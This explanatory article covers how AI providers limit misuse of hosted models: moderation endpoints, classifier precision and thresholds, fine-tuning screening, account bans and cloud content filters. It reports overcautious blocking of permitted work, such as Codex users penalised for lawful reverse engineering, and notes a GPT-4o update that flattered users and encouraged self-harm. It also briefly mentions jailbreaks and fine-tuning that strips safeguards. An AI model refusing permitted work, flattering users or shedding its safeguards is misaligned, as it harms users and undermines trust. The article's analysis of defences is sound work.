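# How AI providers use moderation endpoints, fine-tuning restrictions and account enforcement to limit misuse

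## How a provider can control a model it hosts

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's computers and is reached by customers over the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build such models and sell access to them. Microsoft and Amazon sell access through their cloud services, often to models that other companies built. Some customers type into a chat window. Others are developers whose software sends requests to the model through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). These developers have users of their own, and the provider usually doesn't deal with those users directly.

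Some people use hosted models for fraud, harassment, hacking or making sexual images of people without their consent. Providers forbid this and can also act against it, because every request passes through their machines.

### The path of a request

Suppose a small company runs a language-learning site where users practise Spanish by role-playing with a hosted model. Before the company sends any requests, the provider can decide whether to accept it as a customer. OpenAI once required developers to register each application, but replaced that requirement with automated and manual monitoring in November 2022, according to the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026). Since 20 November 2026, it has required prior approval only for businesses that give third parties direct access to its models. The Spanish site does not need approval because it uses a model within its own product.

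If the company wants a version of the model that talks like a patient teacher, it can upload example conversations for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's parameters. The provider can screen the examples before training and test the customised model before releasing it to the company. Both checks matter because harmless-looking examples can still damage a model's safety training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour. In several of the studies it cites, researchers attacked models through providers' own fine-tuning services.

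Then an end user types a message, and the site's software adds its instructions and sends the whole prompt to the provider. The developer can add safeguards at this stage too. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends log-ins, limits on input length, human review of outputs and use of the company's free moderation endpoint, which returns harm scores and leaves the decision to the developer. The provider may run a classifier (a model that assigns content to categories, usually with a score between 0 and 1) on the prompt. The hosted model then answers or declines. The provider may also run a classifier on the answer before sending it back to the site and the end user.

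Providers can do more with a suspicious request than block it. Anthropic can add instructions to the prompt mid-conversation to steer its model, Claude, away from a harmful answer, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). OpenAI may hold back a response on biology or cybersecurity while it runs a further automated check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reruns a request to one of the newest models on an older one, Opus 4.8, if a classifier flags the request as related to cybersecurity, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026). The session then stays on the older model until the user switches back.

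The last control point is the account. A provider can look across many requests for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as an influence campaign made of posts that each look ordinary. If it finds such a pattern, it can warn the customer or cut off access.

### Rule, refusal, detection and sanction

People often use "moderation" for four different things. A usage policy defines what customers may do, and it applies whether or not anyone notices a breach. A refusal is a behavior the model learned in training, and its only effect is that the model declines to answer. A classifier detects possible misuse by producing a score, and someone still has to decide how to respond. A sanction penalizes the customer, and OpenAI uses warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent account closures.

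A model's refusals do not always match the provider's policy. A cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") may get a forbidden answer out of a model that would normally refuse, and a model may also refuse something the policy allows. Detection does not necessarily mean that a user broke the rules, either. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean they broke a rule.

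A provider can penalize users for work its policy permits if its detection system misclassifies that work. In the autumn of 2026, people were using coding agents to reverse engineer the software in devices they owned, for instance to remove advertising from smart TVs. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) collected reports from users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had received warnings or lost their accounts over such work. Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied publicly that the company does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", and that a fix was coming.

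Providers combine these controls because each one fails against some users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. These are ready only when the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. The paper also found that fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, such as trained refusals, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive.

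### Why the controls do not reach a downloaded model

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a provider that hosts a model can monitor use, limit request rates, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, or weights, the developer loses all these powers over copies that others download.

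When a user runs a private copy of a model, the prompts never pass through the developer's machines, so the developer can't scan them or close the user's account. The developer can publish a filter with the weights, but the user can choose not to run it. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights themselves, but further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to do this, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern.

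A provider can also set usage rules for a model that others host. Meta's Llama 4 comes with an acceptable use policy, and a breach can end the licence, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). But the licence doesn't detect breaches, so Meta would have to learn of one some other way and then take legal action against the user.

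A developer also cannot take back the release of an open-weight model. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. They also stress that this lack of central control makes open weights valuable for independent research and for spreading power more widely. A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers has the usual controls over that service, but a customer it bans can still download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

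### How classifier errors add up

A provider that hosts a model can inspect all of the model's traffic, but the volume is enormous and most requests are permitted, so it uses a classifier to sort them. The classifier scores content, and the provider flags or blocks whatever scores above a threshold it chooses. A false positive is permitted content that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

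Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% break the rules. The classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breaks the rules | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 90%. Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. The classifier is wrong about only one permitted request in a hundred, but there are 999 permitted requests for every violation, and 1% of a very large group swamps 90% of a very small one. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of requests that break the rules:

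precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

For half the flags to be right in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

The 0.1% is an assumption, but a plausible one. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) cites Facebook's own figure that 0.2% of posts contain hate speech, though social media posts are at best a rough guide to what people ask of an AI model.

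Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, found the same effect in a commercial API that screens text for fraud and bullying. The test used 2,332 synthetic messages, about half of them harmful. On the English messages, between 96% and 100% of the API's flags were correct, depending on the category. Tuzhykov then calculated that if only 1% of messages were harmful, the share of correct flags would fall to between 8% and 20% at the pessimistic end of the error margins. That is a lower bound, and in three of the six categories the API made no false flags on English text. Still, a customer who saw only the first set of figures would badly underestimate how much time moderators would spend reviewing false flags.

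Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more violations, and some classifiers miss far more than others at the same false-alarm rate. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared their own classifier with seven open models on their own benchmark. On F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, their classifier scored 88.8% on user requests and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.5%. But when each model could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek only 46.6%. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold slightly can make them miss many more violations. Even Iris Content Guard's result would be hard to accept in the example above, where flagging 5% of permitted traffic would mean 49,950 false alarms to catch 786 violations.

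### What follows for blocking and for review

If the provider in the example automatically blocked every flagged request, it would block about eleven permitted requests for each violation. That may be acceptable when one missed violation could help someone build a biological weapon, but not when the harm is a crude joke. A sensible provider therefore sets different thresholds for different harms and keeps its harshest responses for the highest scores.

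A provider can also check traffic in two stages. Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers", which guard mainly against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and computing use by 23.7%. The later design in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* runs a check that needs very little computing power on all traffic, then passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The first check can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because a flag only triggers the second check. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic estimates that it added roughly 1% to computing use.

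With a false-positive rate of 0.05% and the same recall, about 64% of the flags in the example would be correct. But requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are probably far rarer than one in a thousand. If one request in 100,000 were of this kind, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

Human review is the other obvious remedy, but it is slow and intrudes on users' privacy. At two minutes each, 10,890 flags take 363 hours to review, and reviewers spend most of that time reading the conversations of people who did nothing wrong. They also never see the 100 violations that the classifier missed.

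Account sanctions need even more care. Someone who sends 100 permitted requests to a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance of at least one flag, so a single flag doesn't justify a ban. Even repeated flags can be misleading, because the errors aren't random. If they were, the chance of five or more would be only about 0.3%. In Tuzhykov's test, the false flags were on harmless messages that closely resembled harmful ones, and none were on the 99 unrelated everyday messages. A security researcher or a sexual-health adviser can therefore be flagged week after week for lawful work. This puts them at risk under a system like the one in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, where repeated high-risk requests lead to a warning and then, usually after seven days, a loss of access.

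### What providers and developers need

Providers are held responsible for harm done with their service, often to people who never used it, and this makes them cautious. In *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, OpenAI accepts that its moderation will sometimes flag safe text in order to catch more harmful text. Providers also have a reason not to explain individual decisions in detail, since knowing exactly why a prompt failed would help an attacker write the next one.

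That caution causes problems for developers. A business built on a hosted model needs reliable access, an explanation when a request fails, and someone to contact when the provider makes a mistake. OpenAI sends notices with reasons and links for appeals, but it doesn't promise to restore the account. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer describes a cut-off "with no information flow, no dialog", over requests that the model itself had answered. The developer wants OpenAI to refuse the end user rather than act against the business. This is one person's account, but the complaint is reasonable, because a developer who sees the model answer a request has little indication of a problem until the warning arrives. OpenAI partly addresses this with the safety identifier, a code for each end user that lets the company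 trace abuse to one person.

Customers can also lose access through no fault of their own. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic paused two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after the White House ordered a ban on their use by foreign nationals. In November a developer lost an entire Google account while trying to use Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Sharma's *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026) reports that Google said its anti-hijacking systems had banned the account by mistake. Google added that when someone misuses one of its AI tools, it disables only that tool, and only after a warning. By then other developers were asking whether it was safe to use Gemini, Google's AI model, from their main account.

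Developers who find these controls too unpredictable can stop using the provider's models. Koebler reports that people who reverse-engineer their own devices are already moving away from the big companies' models, and expects reverse-engineering to continue on open-weight models they run themselves.

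## OpenAI's moderation endpoint

Since 2022, OpenAI has offered developers a free tool, the moderation endpoint, for checking messages for harmful content before a provider objects to them. The developer's software sends text or an image to the endpoint, an address on OpenAI's servers, and a classifier scores it for thirteen kinds of harm. Unlike the built-in filters at some cloud companies, the endpoint doesn't block anything itself. Grammarly uses it in its writing assistant, and ElevenLabs combines it with its own tools to scan what its audio products generate, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024).

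### What a developer sends and gets back

A request names the classifier, usually `omni-moderation-latest`, and contains text, an image of up to 20 MB, or both. The classifier scores it in these categories:

| Category | What it covers | Scores images? |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | No |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | No |
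| hate | Hate based on race, gender, religion, disability or another protected trait | No |
| hate/threatening | Hate that includes violence or serious harm | No |
| illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts, such as "how to shoplift" | No |
| illicit/violent | The same, with references to violence or getting a weapon | No |
| self-harm | Content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | Yes |
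| self-harm/intent | A speaker's own self-harm, or plans for it | Yes |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement, instructions or advice on how to self-harm | Yes |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services, but not sex education or wellness | Yes |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | No |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Yes |
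| violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | Yes |

A message that scores high on self-harm/intent may come from someone who needs help, and a crime novel can score high on violence. Before 2024, Mahomed and colleagues had OpenAI's models write 3,309 synopses of 100 popular American TV shows, and the endpoint flagged a substantial portion of them. (OpenAI checks fine-tuned models against a different list of categories.)

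The reply includes an overall true-or-false flag. For each category, it also includes a true-or-false flag, a score between 0 and 1, and a list showing whether the score applies to the text, the image or both.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, shows the endpoint's full response to a frame from a war film. The frame is flagged overall and for violence, which scores 0.86, but not for graphic violence, which scores 0.38. The scores for sexual content and self-harm are close to zero.

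Two applications could rightly treat this frame differently. Suppose that a film archive and a picture-sharing site for children both receive it. The archive expects war films, so it can ignore the violence score and ask only whether the frame is too graphic for its public pages. Let p be the probability that the frame is graphic, S the cost of showing a graphic image and H the cost of hiding one that isn't. Hiding the frame is the better choice when

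p·S > (1 − p)·H, or equivalently p > H / (H + S)

If the archive thinks that wrongly hiding a frame is twice as bad as wrongly showing one, its threshold is 2/3, and at 0.38 it shows the frame. If the children's site thinks that showing a graphic image is four times as bad as hiding a harmless one, its threshold is 1/5, and it hides the frame. The site would probably hide the frame anyway because of its violence score. But if the site relied only on the endpoint's graphic violence flag, which is false, it would show the frame.

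This calculation treats the score as a probability. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had calibrated the scores to make this roughly true, so about 38 in 100 images scored 0.38 would be graphic. But calibration on OpenAI's test data may not hold for an archive full of war films, so the archive would benefit from checking a few hundred of its own frames by hand.

### Scores with a generated response

Since 4 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, developers have also been able to request moderation scores in the same call that asks a model for an answer, instead of sending a separate request to the endpoint. The reply contains the answer, along with one set of scores for the prompt and another for the answer.

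The model generates its answer whatever the moderation scores are. A reply in *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that the results "do not prevent the model from processing the input". To keep a harmful prompt from reaching the model, the developer has to send it to the standalone endpoint first and wait for the scores. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent benchmark of moderation classifiers, measured this wait at an average of 0.34 seconds per prompt.

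Streaming complicates moderation because many applications show each piece of an answer as the model produces it, but the scores arrive only after the last piece, when the user may have read most of the text. The Spanish-practice site from the previous section could hold back each answer until its scores arrive, which would make conversations feel slower, or show the text immediately and delete it if the scores are bad.

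If a moderation check fails, the response can contain an error instead of scores. OpenAI's sample code stops when this happens, but a developer could write software that treats a missing flag as a clean result. Developers have to decide whether users may see an unchecked answer.

A refusal can also trigger a flag, because a model often mentions the harmful subject when it declines to help. If a user of the Spanish site says they want to hurt themselves, the model might refuse to continue the role-play and give a helpline number. If the site hides every flagged answer, it may hide that number too.

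The scores also leave out the names and descriptions of any tools the model uses, such as a search engine or a booking system. They do cover what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns, when these appear in the conversation.

OpenAI asks developers to treat the scores "as signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways developers use scoring tools like this one. Some show the score to a human moderator, who makes the decision. Others act automatically on the clear cases and send a moderator only the content near the threshold. Sites with little money may delete everything that scores above the threshold. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind a similar service, Perspective API, discourages full automation because its models make mistakes. OpenAI's guide suggests filtering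 content, sending it for review or intervening with the accounts that submit it, but it doesn't recommend thresholds for any of these.

### What the endpoint misses by design

The endpoint doesn't classify audio. Developers of voice applications can transcribe speech and send the text, but a transcript loses tone of voice, which may be the only thing that makes a sentence threatening.

Seven of the thirteen categories cover only text. According to the guide, an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in those categories. The war-film example shows tiny numbers instead, such as 0.0012 for harassment, but the list of input types beside each of them is empty, which means the classifier did not assess the image for that harm.

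This matters most for sexual content involving minors. The classifier doesn't check photographs for it but still returns a score at or near zero, which a developer who stores only the scores could take to mean that the photograph contains none. OpenAI tells developers never to send this model known or suspected child sexual abuse material, and offers approved organisations a separate image classifier for it. The model doesn't check images for hate either, so a photograph of a racist banner gets no meaningful hate score, although a developer could extract the words with text-recognition software and submit them as text.

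OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the classifier and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. Suppose the Spanish site blocks sexual content that scores above 0.6, and a new version gives 0.55 to messages that used to score 0.65. The site would start letting those messages through, and no error message would alert the developer. When OpenAI released the current model in September 2024, it promised that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". That promise has hardly been tested, because the model OpenAI documented in June 2026 was the same one. A careful developer would keep a set of labelled examples and rerun them after each update.

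### How OpenAI built the classifier

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described the original classifier in a 2022 paper. Harmful content is rare, so random samples of ordinary traffic contain few examples for a classifier to learn from. The team used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help select what people label next, such as content with high or uncertain scores. They then retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process.

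OpenAI still works in much the same way. According to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2 June 2026), it combined active learning, expert labels, synthetic examples and real-world data stripped of identifying details for the current model.

The synthetic examples address a bias. Hateful text often names a social group, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate. OpenAI wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a demographic group, which made the sentence an example of hate, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it a safe example. The classifier then had to learn that the word "black" alone doesn't make a sentence hateful.

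OpenAI measured the effect with AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers every possible threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of harmful examples in the test. In an earlier version of the classifier, adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI says the examples reduced the bias "to some degree", but that its models may still have it.

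The 2024 version is built on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models. It added image scores and the two illicit categories. OpenAI reports these AUPRC figures for text:

| Main category | AUPRC | Subcategories |
|---|---:|---|
| sexual | 0.950 | minors 0.872 |
| violence | 0.875 | graphic 0.822 |
| self-harm | 0.841 | intent 0.826, instructions 0.673 |
| harassment | 0.832 | threatening 0.637 |
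| hate | 0.790 | threatening 0.711 |
| illicit | 0.747 | violent 0.725 |

Every subcategory scores lower than its main category. This may be partly because the subcategories are rarer, which lowers the score that guessing would achieve, so the figures don't strictly rank the categories by difficulty. Still, the two lowest figures are for threatening harassment and self-harm instructions, which are both serious harms.

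The document is dated 2026, but OpenAI ran these tests on datasets available in September 2024. It gives no accuracy figure for images, and no precision or recall at the thresholds the endpoint uses to flag content. A developer would need that precision or recall to estimate how many permitted messages the endpoint will flag.

OpenAI reported that its new moderation model did 42% better overall than the previous one on an internal test of 40 languages, and improved in 98% of them. For languages with little training data, such as Khmer and Swati, the gain was 70%. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times the old result), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). Gains that large mostly reflect how poorly the old model did in those languages. The new model scored higher in Spanish, German, Italian, Polish, Vietnamese, Portuguese, French, Chinese and Indonesian than the old one had in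 English.

### Audits of hate-speech scores

Hartmann and colleagues ran the largest independent audit of commercial moderation services. They sent about five million queries to five services, using English text that people had already labelled as hateful or not. They finished in August 2024, a few weeks before OpenAI replaced its moderation model, so their results for OpenAI apply to the old one.

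They used several datasets because hate takes different forms. Civil Comments contains long, mostly explicit comments, HateXplain contains short explicit posts, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied hate. Roughly half the texts in each dataset are hateful. Each cell in the table shows the false-positive rate, followed by the share of hateful texts the service missed.

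| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% |
| Perspective API | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% |

The table leaves out a fourth dataset, ToxiGen, because the error rates given there for OpenAI don't fit the accuracy given beside them.

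OpenAI's endpoint flagged four in ten harmless posts in HateXplain and missed more than half of the hateful ones in SBIC. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that poor thresholds caused some of the errors, because the services did better on AUC, which covers all thresholds, than on accuracy. This is weak evidence, since AUC is usually higher than accuracy even at the best threshold. But their complaint about the lack of guidance on interpreting scores is fair. Perspective API's documentation explained how to interpret a toxicity score of 0.7 compared with 0.9, and OpenAI's had nothing similar.

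If one comment in a hundred were hateful and OpenAI's endpoint had the same error rates as on Civil Comments, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. Ordinary traffic may well be easier to classify than a test set, however.

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the names of social groups drove the errors. They took sentences that mentioned a marginalised group, replaced the name with that of the corresponding dominant group, and compared the scores, using more than 25,000 template sentences and about 9,000 pairs based on real posts. Most marginalised groups drew higher hate scores than their counterparts, and LGBTQIA+ terms had the strongest effect across all five services. OpenAI's endpoint seemed the least biased of the five, and its synthetic training examples may have helped.

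The endpoint still had trouble with some groups. The audit used an AUC-based measure of how well OpenAI's scores separated hateful from harmless text. On Civil Comments, the endpoint scored 87% for comments about Latino people, but 74% for those about Muslims, 73% for Black people and 72% for LGBTQIA+ people. On HateXplain, the figure for LGBTQIA+ people was 95%, which suggests that the kind of text matters at least as much as the group.

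Two of the researchers also read a sample of the mistakes. Among texts that OpenAI's endpoint had wrongly flagged, 15% were neutral statements that mentioned a group, 12% were descriptive statements, 10% used a reclaimed slur or similar language, and 6% argued against hate. The most common identifiable reason for a miss was implied hate, at 19%. The researchers disagreed with some of the datasets' labels, judging that 10% of OpenAI's supposed false positives were hateful and that 12% of its supposed misses were not, so the true error rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

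Some evidence suggests that the current model has similar problems. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the community concerned labelled each of 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, and the paper compared their labels with the endpoint's hate and harassment scores. Posts that the community considered reclaimed often got high scores, while many derogatory uses of the slur against women scored close to zero for hate.

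A hate score doesn't estimate how many community members would find a post derogatory, so the comparison is loose, as Chance and Chang acknowledge. Their paper also reports written explanations from "Omni-Moderation" and measures how its labels changed with the instructions. The endpoint takes no instructions and returns only flags and scores, so those results can't apply to it.

### How it handles harmful requests

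People also use the endpoint to screen what users ask an AI model, which is a different task from finding hate speech. Waibl and colleagues tested it on 1,100 harmful prompts in eleven categories and 300 benign ones. It caught 74.1% of the harmful prompts and flagged 2.3% of the benign ones. It ranked 18th of 24 systems by detection rate, and the leader, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9%. When tested on model answers, the endpoint caught 69.9% of the harmful ones, ranking 22nd of 23, and flagged 0.7% of the benign ones.

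The average hides a large spread. For prompts, the endpoint caught:

- 95% of those about physical harm and of those about harm to minors
- 90% about hacking and 88% about weapons of mass destruction
- 87% about self-harm and 84% about other illegal activities
- 76% of hate speech and 68% of sexual content
- 47% of the "integrity and quality" prompts (such as taking credit for a colleague's work), 46% about invading privacy and 38% about manipulating people

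The endpoint has no separate category for the last three kinds of harm. Excluding them raises its average to about 85%, compared with 96% for Qwen3Guard on the same eight categories, so the endpoint's narrower list explains much but not all of the gap.

The benchmark's definitions also differ from OpenAI's. One of the benchmark's harmful sexual prompts asks how to avoid being recognised at an orgy. OpenAI's sexual category covers content meant to arouse, which arguably excludes a practical question from an adult. A "miss" on this prompt may therefore be correct under OpenAI's definition, and a developer who runs a sexual-health service would not want it flagged.

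The low false-positive rate also calls for caution. It represents only about seven of 300 prompts (2.3%), so the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 5%. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline prompts, so their results provide little evidence about the false-positive rate for borderline requests from a security researcher or a novelist.

### Mistral's endpoint

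The French company Mistral AI offers a close equivalent. Its *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) introduced a text classifier with nine categories, which the company also used in its own chatbot. The successor, *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026), came out on 1 March 2026 and is free. It can read up to 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once, enough for a long conversation. At the time of the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI advised developers to split long texts into chunks of under 2,000 characters for better accuracy, but didn't explain what to do if the classifier flagged only one chunk.

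Mistral's classifier also has a category for jailbreaks, which OpenAI's endpoint lacks. The two companies define sexual content differently. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411* describes the earlier version of its classifier, in which the sexual category included material that explicitly depicts nudity. OpenAI's definition depends on whether the content is meant to arouse. A life-drawing class's description of a nude model could therefore count as sexual under Mistral's earlier definition but not under OpenAI's.

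Mistral deprecated its 2024 classifier on 31 March 2026, thirty days after releasing the new one. The new classifier has revised categories for dangerous content, criminal content and jailbreaks, so developers had to update their settings as well as the model name.

Mistral AI gave only ranges for the accuracy of its earlier classifier. On an internal test set, precision was between 0.8 and 0.9 and recall between 0.7 and 0.99, depending on the category. Mistral advises developers who want fewer false positives to set their own thresholds on the raw scores.

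For most developers, though, Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* recommends putting moderation rules in the request to the chat model. Mistral's service then applies the rules, so developers don't have to make a separate call or write code for thresholds. OpenAI's combined request only returns scores, so developers have to write the threshold code themselves.

### Classifiers that apply the developer's own policy

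Developers using OpenAI's moderation endpoint can change the score thresholds but not the definitions of its thirteen categories. A forum for recovering gamblers might want to remove betting tips, but changing the thresholds won't help because none of the categories covers them.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard removes this limit by checking content against a policy that the developer writes in ordinary language. The open-weight model comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of model, gave it the policy and required output format as developer instructions, and the conversation separately as user content. This should make it harder for a user to pass off a message as part of the policy.

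Good policies are difficult to write. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) released six that developers can start from, on graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods and services. OpenAI drew on advice from two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai. Developers can use the policies to filter content as it arrives or to review it later, and can translate or rewrite them. The role-play policy covers content that the endpoint's categories don't, such as a romantic but non-explicit conversation between a chatbot and a fourteen-year-old, which a developer may still want to stop.

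OpenAI calls these policies a starting point and says they don't reflect all of its internal rules. It advises developers to combine them with other protections, such as user controls and monitoring.

In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught 89.0% of harmful prompts and 90.2% of harmful answers, which is 15 and 20 percentage points more than the endpoint. It flagged none of the benign examples. Most of the difference on prompts came from the privacy, manipulation and "integrity and quality" categories. The endpoint did slightly better on hate speech, catching 76% compared with 71%, but the category had 100 prompts, so the difference could easily be chance. The safeguard model took about half a second per prompt, compared with a third of a second for the endpoint, and cost about 8 cents per thousand prompts.

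Other companies are building similar classifiers. In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that handles text and images. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026), the developer writes the policy as a question, and the model answers yes or no with a score. Ovalle and colleagues used a version with 3 billion parameters, far smaller than either version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

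A model may not follow a written policy well. Chance and Chang tested this with ShieldGemma, a Google classifier that also takes its policy as text, by adding a sentence saying that reclaimed slurs are not a violation. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, as they had hoped, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change helped ShieldGemma recognise more of the reclaimed posts but raised the risk that it would miss real abuse.

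More detailed instructions can make results worse. Waibl and colleagues gave general-purpose models three prompts for the same moderation task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time with a short prompt that simply asked whether the text was harmful, 86.1% with a longer, policy-style prompt, and 89.8% when the longer prompt also listed the harm categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead improved with more detail, from 74.5% with the short prompt to 84.5% with either of the longer ones. Neither model is a dedicated policy classifier, but a developer writing a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard would be wise to test several wordings on labelled examples before relying on one.

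## Built-in content filters at Microsoft, Google and Amazon

OpenAI's moderation endpoint only scores content. The filters that Microsoft, Google and Amazon build into their cloud services can also block a prompt before the model answers it, or an answer before the customer receives it. All three companies let customers adjust them. Microsoft's filters are on by default and hard to turn off completely, while Google and Amazon leave most of the choice to the customer.

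A publisher might use software that edits novels with a hosted model. An editor selects a passage, the software sends it with an instruction such as "tighten the dialogue", and the model returns a new version. If the passage is an explicit sex scene between two adults, it has to pass a filter twice, once in the prompt and again in the answer.

The publisher could use Foundry, the Microsoft platform that now includes the Azure OpenAI service. It could also use Google's Gemini API or Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models.

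| | Microsoft Foundry | Gemini API | Bedrock Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct |
| What the levels measure | Severity | Probability | Confidence, which is a kind of probability |
| Levels | Safe, low, medium, high | Negligible, low, medium, high | None, low, medium, high |
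| If the customer changes nothing | Blocks medium and high | Adjustable filters are off | There is no guardrail |
| Who can turn off blocking | Approved customers | Any customer | Any customer |

Each service also has a category for jailbreaks and similar attacks. Only Microsoft has a separate category for self-harm.

### Severity and probability

A severity score estimates how bad the content is, while a probability score estimates how likely it is to be harmful at all. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A classifier may be more confident that the first is unsafe, although a reader may find the second more severe.

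A classifier can give the publisher's sex scene a high probability score because the scene is clearly explicit. On a severity scale, though, sex between consenting adults should rank below rape or child abuse. A filter that blocks only "high" content would probably block the scene if it measured probability, but might allow it if it measured severity.

The opposite can happen with an ambiguous threat. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a message about a package for a hospital is a bomb threat, and a 90% chance that another message is a real insult. If a real bomb threat does 1,000 units of harm and an insult does 5, the expected harm is

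- bomb threat: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50
- insult: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

A filter based only on probability would block the insult and pass the possible bomb threat, while one based only on severity would do the reverse, even though the message about the package is 95% likely to be innocent. A customer with a probability filter can partly make up for this by setting stricter thresholds for more dangerous categories. But each category has only one threshold, so the love scene and a description of a rape get the same treatment if the classifier assigns both the same probability of being explicit.

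Businesses can also rent Gemini through Google Cloud, which scores each answer for both the probability and the severity of harm. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the default method blocks an answer if either score reaches the customer's threshold. In one of Google's sample responses, the hate-speech probability is rated "negligible" (0.11) and the severity "low" (0.28). At the strictest setting for hate speech, the default method would block an answer with those scores because of its severity, but the alternative method, which uses only probability, would not.

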